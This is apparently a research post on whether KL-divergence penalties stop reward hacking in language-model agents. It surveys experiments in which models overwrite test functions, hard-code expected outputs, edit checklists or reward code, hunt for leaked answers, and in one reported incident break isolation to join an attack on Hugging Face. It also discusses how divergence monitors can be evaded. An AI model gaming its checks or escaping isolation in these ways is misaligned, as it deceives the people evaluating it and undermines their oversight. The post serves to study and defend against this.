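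With the rule-based grader, the penalty made almost no difference to the 1.5B model and lowered the 0.5B model's score by about eight percentage points. The team set β to 0.05 without tuning it for these problems, so a weaker penalty might have done less harm. They trained the 0.5B models three times each, and the eight-point drop is much larger than the variation between those runs. They don't report this variation for the 1.5B models, so the improvement from 1.9% to 55.5% may come from a single run of each kind.

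### Better than stopping early?

Ackermann and colleagues also trained models to follow general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, using a reward model. In this experiment they did tune the strength of each method, and they stopped each run early based on its win rate during training. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, compared the trained model's replies with reference replies. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

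| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty still won by 4 to 9 points when the unpenalized runs were stopped at a good moment. This is weak evidence that the penalty and early stopping are not equivalent. The team repeated the whole procedure three times at 1.5B, including reward-model training, and the win rate with the KL penalty was 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%. Reward-model quality evidently mattered more than the choice among the three regularization methods.

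A third set of experiments, on summaries of Reddit posts, tested whether staying close to the original model in particular helps. Reference resets let the policy drift further from the original model, yet they raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Only Qwen 2.5 1.5B did not improve (82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them).

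As an earlier section showed, resets have the same theoretical optimum as a weaker penalty with a fixed reference. Ackermann and colleagues therefore tried weaker fixed penalties on Pythia 1B, with β from 0.03 to 0.08, but none matched the resets. Lowering β in stages while keeping the original reference helped, but not as much as resets did. They attribute the advantage of resets to the long training between them, which lets the policy settle on flatter parts of the reward. The best results in this experiment did not come from keeping the policy closest to the original model.

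The team acknowledge that gradient regularization may favor wrong answers if the reward around them is flat, and that it could then even cause reward hacking. This weakness matters for coding agents because a function that overwrites the tests can be written in many ways and still earn the full reward, so the reward around that exploit may well be flat. The team's experiments included no such exploit.

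### Coding tasks with described exploits

The UK AI Security Institute team that repeated Anthropic's experiment with open models ran the most direct sweep of β on hackable coding tasks. In the prompt for these runs, the team described the same three exploits as in the documents from their other experiment and told the model not to use them.

The main sweep covered four models (Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B) with β at 0, 0.005 and 0.02. All four learned to cheat at most of these values. In one run, the 32B Olmo model learned to cheat and later stopped. A second sweep added β = 0.1 for the 32B Olmo model only and varied how fully the prompt described the exploits. The model learned to cheat sooner and more consistently when β was lower and when the prompt explained the exploits in detailed English.

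In a third set of runs, the team fixed β at 0.02 and trained the 7B Olmo model with each of six prompt endings, ranging from a request not to hack to a request to hack. The model learned to hack with all six, and did so soonest when the prompt encouraged hacking.

This is unsurprising given the closed-form optimum. Passing the tests earned a reward of 4, which could outweigh the penalty for up to 200 nats of divergence at β = 0.02 and up to 40 nats at β = 0.1. With 40 nats of divergence, a policy can always use an exploit that the reference would use once in 10<sup>17</sup> attempts, and the reference is surely far more likely than that to use an exploit described in the prompt. At these values, the penalty therefore probably did more to delay cheating than to prevent it. A developer who stops training after a fixed number of steps could still benefit from the delay.

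The higher penalty may also have affected the models' written reasoning. For each of the two Olmo models, the team compared a run with β set to 0 and a run with β set to 0.02. With the penalty, the models more often reasoned as if they meant to solve the problem, then used an exploit that the reasoning had not mentioned. This happened in the 7B model even though the hacking rates were similar in both runs. The team explicitly do not claim that the penalty caused the difference, because they did not repeat the comparisons. Their training plots also rely on a search for hacking-related words, which counts cases where a model mentions an exploit only to reject it.

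A plausible mechanism is that, with k3 in the loss, the penalty pushes about equally hard against any unlikely token. Rewriting a long passage of reasoning changes many tokens, while adding an exploit to the final code changes few, so the penalty would do more to preserve honest-looking reasoning than to prevent the exploit. Testing this would require runs that differ only in the estimator and its placement.

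### Overwriting the tests

In the Institute's sweep, the prompt revealed the exploits. In *Steering RL Training*, the environment gives only the name of the function that runs the tests. Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite that function, an exploit it had used or attempted in 0.09% of its replies before training.

That account does not give a KL coefficient, but its authors later extended the environment and reported one. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used a KL penalty with β = 0.001. They trained the model ten times on the standard problem set without a monitor, and cheating replies came to outnumber correct ones in all ten runs.

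This result is expected, given how small the penalty was. If the reference policy uses an exploit 0.09% of the time, a policy that always uses it diverges from the reference by about 7 nats. At β = 0.001, the penalty for this is 0.007, while the reward for passing the tests was 3. β would have to be at least about 0.43, more than 400 times as large, for the best policy to cheat in no more than half its attempts on a problem it could not solve honestly. Wong and colleagues did not vary β, so their result shows only that a weak penalty failed.

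At the same β, fewer runs turned to cheating when the problems were easier. The untrained model solved about 20% of the standard set and 49% of an easier set. On the easier set, only 60% of the runs turned to cheating, and they did so about 70 steps later on average than on the standard set. Honest solutions passed more often early in training, so the exploit had less of an advantage over them.

### Several turns with feedback

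*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a task closer to an agent's work. Qwen3-8B wrote a program, was shown which visible test had failed, and could revise the program, with up to three turns of 600 tokens each. It could not edit the tests, but it could write a program that just printed the expected outputs. A separate set of hidden tests helped identify such programs.

They trained the model for 120 steps with β at 0.1 and at 0.0001, then tested it on other problems.

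| β | Exploit share | Honest passes, out of all attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 85.1% | 8.3% |
| 0.0001 | 91.3% | 5.0% |

Increasing the penalty coefficient β a thousandfold lowered the exploit share by six percentage points. The implied hacking rate fell only from roughly 52% to 47% of attempts. The stronger penalty left more honest passes but did not come close to preventing the exploit.

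Much of this is due to the prompt, which told the model that printing the expected outputs counted as success. With this kind of prompt, the untrained model already took a shortcut in about a fifth of runs. If the reference policy cheats 20% of the time, a policy that always cheats needs to diverge from it by only 1.6 nats. At β = 0.1 that is a penalty of 0.16, against a reward of 1. With a neutral prompt, the untrained model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of runs, and Jiang and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of β values with that prompt.

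### Comparing β across experiments

The same β can be a strong penalty in one experiment and a weak one in another, because the reward for a pass varies. Dividing that reward by β gives the divergence at which the penalty cancels it. By this measure, the penalties in these experiments differ by a factor of 1,000.

| Experiment | β | Reward for a pass | Nats that a pass pays for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
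| Jiang and colleagues, stronger penalty | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Ackermann and colleagues, GSM8K | 0.05 | 2 | 40 |
| The Institute, 32B Olmo only | 0.1 | 4 | 40 |
| The Institute, all four models | 0.02 | 4 | 200 |
| Wong and colleagues | 0.001 | 3 | 3,000 |
| Jiang and colleagues, weaker penalty | 0.0001 | 1 | 10,000 |

The last column is only a rough guide. It leaves out the rewards for formatting and the way the programs scale rewards, and it is calculated as if each program penalized the total divergence of a run. The programs of Wong and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues divide each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of its group, so the size of the reward doesn't affect the advantage. If one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is about 2.6 whether the reward for passing is 1 or 3. Ackermann and colleagues use a version of GRPO without this division.

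The tasks were also much shorter than most agents' work. Replies in the GSM8K experiments had at most 768 tokens, and a run in the three-turn experiment had at most 1,800. None of these teams varied β on runs with dozens of tool calls, where harmless changes of wording would add far more to the total divergence. Only the Institute's team varied β on models with more than 8 billion parameters, and they reported few repeated runs. I would put little weight on differences of a few percentage points here.

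### Odd-looking and ordinary exploits

Most of these results fit the interpretation that the KL penalty suppresses exploits unlike anything the reference policy produces, such as stray brackets and invented tags, but does little against exploits that look like ordinary code.

The exploits in the coding experiments look like ordinary code that programmers often write as placeholders or while debugging. Some of Qwen3-4B's replacement test functions returned immediately, some printed results without checking them, and some checked only the examples given in the problem.

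The arithmetic also supports this reading. If a reply contains 50 stray symbols, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the reference, and the policy makes them certain, they add 345 nats to the reply's log-ratio. Overwriting the tests required about 7 nats, and printing the expected outputs required 1.6. A penalty that allows 40 nats per pass would rule out the stray symbols but permit the other two exploits. This could explain why the penalty helped on GSM8K but barely changed the exploit share in the three-turn experiment, where it was apparently stricter.

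Two other results support this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studies methods that learn directly from preference comparisons, found that models with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. Writing a longer reply is an easy way to raise a flawed grader's score without writing anything the reference wouldn't. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, the penalty preserved wrong answers that the reference already gave.

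But the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The team observed the brackets and tags in the 0.5B model, where the KL penalty raised accuracy by only 3.5 points, about as much as the results varied between runs. The much larger gain was in the 1.5B model, and the team does not describe the exploit that had ruined that model. Gradient regularization, which uses no reference model, worked better than the KL penalty in both cases, so staying close to a reference is not the only way to prevent such output.

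The experiments differ in more than how the exploits look. The brackets fooled a language model acting as judge, whereas the coding exploits got past a program that runs tests. The Institute's prompts described the exploits, and the three-turn prompt permitted them, which made the exploits more likely under the reference policy. The penalty did have some effect on ordinary-looking exploits, since the Institute's 32B model learned them later at higher β.

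In theory, the penalty depends on how likely the reference is to produce a run, and the run's appearance is probably only a proxy for that. An odd-looking run can be fairly likely once it has begun. The silent teacher's empty replies were strange for a teacher, but they added almost no divergence after the first few exchanges. Similarly, after ten stray brackets, an eleventh may be quite probable under the reference. Conversely, an exploit in clean, ordinary code might combine so many unusual choices that the penalty suppresses it.

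A good test would put both kinds of exploit in the same task. Egashira and colleagues' verifier, which accepted any answer containing a chosen phrase, would suit this well. A researcher could choose an ordinary phrase and a string of symbols, measure how often the reference policy produces each, and train at several values of β. The interpretation would be wrong if the model still learned to use the symbols under a penalty that stopped it from using the much likelier phrase, or if a moderate β stopped it from using the phrase without impeding honest learning.

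The same set-up could separate the effect of an output's appearance from the effect of its probability by comparing a phrase with a string of symbols that the reference produces equally often. If β affects both in the same way, only their probability matters. If the symbols disappear at a lower β than the phrase, the estimator may be one cause, because k3 in the loss responds more to the number of unusual tokens than to how unusual each one is. The experiment should also include runs trained without a penalty and stopped at the same divergence from the reference. If the symbols are just as rare in those runs, the penalty has done no more than early stopping would.

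## Exploits by agents after training has ended

After training, the KL penalty affects an agent only through the weights it helped shape. How well those weights keep the agent from cheating depends on how closely its work resembles the training tasks. It also depends on the reference model, because an agent can cheat without having moved away from its reference.

### An average over training tasks

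Developers measure divergence in training as an average over tasks, so a large divergence on a few tasks barely raises the average. Suppose the policy matches the reference on 99% of tasks and diverges by 20 nats on the other 1%, where the agent can edit the tests. The average is 0.2 nats. More than half of batches of 64 tasks would include none of the divergent tasks and would show no divergence.

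Averaging doesn't weaken the penalty on the rare tasks, because training averages the reward in the same way. But the average divergence can rise when the mix of tasks changes. If a customer's code bases all had editable tests, every run would fall within that 1%, at 20 nats per run. For an exploit that the reference uses once in 10,000 runs, the event bound gives a limit of about 4% of runs on the training mix, where the average is 0.2 nats, but at 20 nats it allows the exploit in every run.

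The KL penalty is averaged over the contexts that occur in training, so it doesn't cover any others. Two networks that behave identically on every training task incur the same penalty, even if they would respond differently to an unfamiliar tool. Cohen and colleagues' theorem uses a stricter measure, the highest divergence over everything the agent might observe. A limit on that measure would also hold in unfamiliar contexts, but a training program can't compute the measure by sampling runs, because it would have to consider every possible sequence of tool results.

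### Exploits without any change to the weights

A policy identical to its reference has zero divergence from it in every context. It can still cheat, because the reference's own chance of cheating depends on the context, and an agent's context fills up with test results, error messages and its own earlier attempts. Several teams have studied this by giving feedback to models whose weights stayed fixed. Their experiments show what a model can do without moving any further from its original reference. Developers had already trained these models in various ways, and the experiments don't measure how far that training had moved each one.

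An early example is *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), in which one model both judged and edited 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, the model scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes as the judge, then rewrote it as the author. Human annotators scored the same versions. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores ended up far above the human scores, which fell in the last round. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores rose toward the end.

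The conversation shared by the author and the judge, rather than the essays themselves, apparently inflated GPT-3.5's scores. When it judged the essays one at a time, without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the humans'. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the author and the judge were given different numbers of earlier rounds. The exploit was therefore mild, and there was no sign of a plan to deceive the judge.

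*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) tested models on a more serious exploit. In one task, a model could earn the full reward only by editing a checklist so that unfinished research appeared complete. After each failed attempt, the model saw its reward, was prompted to reflect on how to do better, and tried again with the full history in its context. GPT-4o-mini never cheated in 10,000 attempts without feedback, but it cheated in 2% of the sequences of attempts with feedback. For the three stronger models, the share of sequences that included cheating rose from just above 0% on the first attempt to as much as 97%.

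Repetition alone can't plausibly explain the GPT-4o-mini result. Zero cases in 10,000 attempts suggest a rate below about 0.03%, and at that rate the model would need about 67 independent attempts to have a 2% chance of cheating at least once. But the task couldn't be completed honestly, and the prompt to reflect on a low reward pushed the model to look for another way. Feedback alone never led to cheating on the most extreme task, where the model could edit the code that computed its reward.

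Cheating that a model discovers this way can also end up in later training data. McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on its own successful attempts. When those attempts came from sequences with feedback, the fine-tuned model edited its reward code in two of three repetitions, though only rarely. It never did so after training on single attempts, but two of those three repetitions stopped early because too few attempts succeeded.

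Later work found similar behavior in programming. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test results and let them revise their code but not the tests. It reports that even the latest models often changed their programs to satisfy the wrong tests, and that training on such cases reduced the problem without removing it. In an appendix experiment in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents repeatedly tried to improve code using measurements of its performance. The measured score improved but performance on the real task did not in 73.8% of attempts to speed up GPU programs and 46.8% of attempts on a set of algorithm problems. These figures may include ordinary overfitting as well as cheating.

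*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for the effect of context. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' work and knew that any submission that passed the visible tests would be accepted. With an empty record, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat and 34% of those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

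### Gridworlds for language models

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested models both with fixed weights and after KL-regularized training. They turned small grid games into text. Each game has an observed reward, which the agent can earn, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted. The prompt showed the grid and the available moves but didn't explain the goal.

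In a boat-racing game, the agent is supposed to complete laps but can also earn reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow. Without any training on the game, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. In a second game, a supervisor, when present, punishes the agent for taking a shortcut. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden one. But the models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, which weakens this gap as evidence of cheating. A model that doesn't know the goal may also be misunderstanding the game rather than cheating. When Qwen3-235B-Instruct was told to complete laps, its hidden reward in the boat race rose from −9 to 22, which was less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned without being told.

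Çağatan and Zhao then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using GRPO and a KL coefficient of 0.01. Before training, the models scored close to the minimum and showed no such gap between the two rewards. Afterward, the 7B and 14B models earned about 22 in the boat race by going back and forth, while their hidden reward was near zero. This happened despite the penalty, but the team tried only one coefficient, so the experiment can't show whether a stronger penalty would have prevented it. The lack of a gap before training also doesn't show that the original models would avoid exploits, since they could barely play.

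### Small chances over many calls and retries

Even a small chance of cheating adds up when an agent has many opportunities. If an agent has a 0.5% chance of starting an exploit at each of 40 tool calls, the chance that it does so at some point in the run is

1 − 0.995<sup>40</sup> ≈ 18%

A policy that copies its reference would have this rate at zero divergence. If training doubled the chance at each call to 1%, the rate per run would rise to 33%, and the divergence over the whole run would be less than 0.08 nats.

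Retries add further opportunities. The table gives the chance of at least one exploit, with 40 tool calls per run.

| Chance at each call | One run | Three runs | Ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 5% | 87% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

These figures assume that every call has the same independent chance of an exploit, which won't be exactly true of real agents. If exploits are possible on only a tenth of tasks, and each call on those tasks has a 5% chance of one, the average is still 0.5% per call, but only about 9% of runs include an exploit. Failed attempts can instead raise the share of runs with an exploit, because the error messages they leave in the context can make cheating more likely at the next call.

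Many systems also select among attempts, for example by running an agent again until the tests pass. On the hard task from an earlier section, the reference solves the problem honestly in 0.1% of attempts and cheats in 1%. With up to 100 independent attempts, the system accepts a cheat 61% of the time and an honest solution 6% of the time. With up to 400 attempts, the figures are 90% and 9%, almost exactly what training at β = 0.1 would produce. Selection favors passing runs just as training does, even if the weights are still those of the reference.

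If the system keeps the highest-scoring attempt instead of the first that passes, it becomes even more likely to choose exploits that score above honest work. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting more strongly on an imperfect score must eventually make the results worse, and proposes tuning the strength of selection as a remedy.

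### How often current agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan regularly publishes tests of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

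The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
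| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over scenarios and, like an average divergence, can hide behavior concentrated in a few cases. A model that cheated in 20% of runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also average 0.8%.

Models seem to cheat more on harder programming tasks. In *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), nine models each made three attempts at 20 tasks from large open-source projects such as Linux. Each task was to make a change that the project's programmers had since made, so the project's later history contained the answer. Gui removed that history and blocked the internet, but nearly every model looked for the answer anyway, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. They searched the version history, tried to reach the project's website or scanned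 the rest of the computer. These searches for the answer clustered on the harder tasks. Only Claude Opus 4.8 did nothing that Gui considered cheating.

Gui counted attempts to find the answer, since there was none to find. Some of the commands that counted, such as listing the installed source code and headers, could also be part of honest work. Programmers type most of these commands every day, so a reference model may assign each of them a fairly high probability, even in a run that uses them to hunt for the answer. The KL penalty may then do little to discourage them.

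Cheating was also common in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests. The Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it analysed attempted to cheat in some runs, and the Institute regards its counts as lower bounds. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, so the Institute infers that training methods matter a great deal.

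The most serious known case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. Of 533 agents that had been communicating for some hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. With tens of thousands of agents running, something that only one in 10,000 would start is likely to happen, and it can then change the context for hundreds of others.

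Nobody can attribute any of these figures to a strong or weak KL penalty, because the developers have not published the training settings. Gray Swan's best and worst models may differ in their penalties, but they surely also differ in their training tasks, verifiers and data. Gui believes that the models learned to search for answers in training environments that leaked them. This is plausible, but Gui did not test it. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training had produced the agents' behavior.

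Comparing closely related models would be more informative. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares sibling models to study whether reinforcement learning as a whole is associated with more exploits on tool-use tasks. Testing the effect of the KL penalty would require sibling models that differ only in its coefficient, β.

### Tracking the divergence while the agent works

A developer could keep the reference model running after training and compare the agent with it. Before each tool call, a program would pass the agent's latest text through the reference model, add the log-ratios of the new tokens to a running total, and stop the run if the total exceeded a limit.

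This would give a stronger guarantee than the same limit on average divergence. If the program carries out commands only while the total is at most L, then no permitted course of action is more than e<sup>L</sup> times as likely under the agent as under the reference. Adding up all the ways of carrying out an exploit gives

agent's rate ≤ e<sup>L</sup> × reference's rate

With a limit of 20 nats on every run, an exploit that the reference policy uses once in a trillion runs would occur in less than 0.05% of runs. The event bound allows it in up to 74% of runs when 20 nats is only the average.

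The tracker would also catch exploits that an agent uses only occasionally. In the example with very large rewards, the agent used an exploit in one run out of a thousand, while the reference used it in one out of a billion. The average divergence was about 0.013 nats, but in a run with the exploit, the log-ratio would reach ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats, so a limit of 10 nats would stop that run.

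The main obstacle to limiting an agent's log-ratio to the reference policy is that useful work also raises it. Zhu and colleagues measured log-ratios of about 228 nats per run in successful terminal agents, so a limit of 10 or 20 nats would have stopped most of those runs. A limit above 228 nats would let them finish, but it would also permit exploits that the reference policy almost never uses.

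An agent often departs from the reference in its written reasoning, which the developer would miss by counting only the tool calls to reduce this total. In the earlier example of an agent that overwrites the tests, its remark that it could change them accounted for 6.9 of the 9.2 nats. Given that remark, the commands that follow are fairly likely under the reference, so a tracker that skipped the reasoning would record only 2.3 nats.

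Running the reference also costs money. If it is as large as the agent, it doubles the memory needed for weights, and it has to process every tool result as well as everything the agent writes. It would add less delay than this extra work suggests, because it can check a finished turn in one pass instead of writing it token by token. Customers of a closed model couldn't set this up themselves, because they have no access to its reference.

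### Building the limit into the agent

The other option is to build a cap into the policy, as in Cohen and colleagues' silent-teacher experiment. Because the reference is part of the agent, the cap would still apply after training, even in contexts that training didn't cover. The agent would also learn to work within the cap, whereas a tracker added later would interrupt an agent that had learned without one.

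The experiment needed little extra computation because the trained part was a single layer on top of the reference, so the two shared nearly all their processing. If all the agent's weights were retrained, it would need the reference's predictions before writing each token, so the reference could no longer check a whole turn at once. The experiment used conversations of at most 512 tokens and no tools, so it doesn't show whether an agent could learn difficult tasks under such a cap.

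Under either method, the developer has to decide what happens when the agent reaches the limit. Stopping the run or asking a person would be safer than handing the run over to the reference. If the agent has already started to alter a test file, the reference may well finish the edit, just as Mixtral continued the silence that the teacher had begun.

The developer must also decide when the total resets to zero. If every run gets a new budget, an exploit can still spread from one run to the next through shared files while using little of each run's budget. Cohen and colleagues' theorem instead assumes a single limit for the agent's whole lifetime, which would be very hard to combine with months of useful work.

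Neither method would stop an exploit that is likely under the reference. In the experiments with fixed weights, a tracker that used the tested model as the reference would have read zero throughout, even as McKee-Reid and colleagues' models went from almost never cheating to cheating in most sequences. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% of Vaid's agents cheated. If a reference cheated at that rate, an agent could cheat every time in that situation with a KL divergence of about 0.06 nats.
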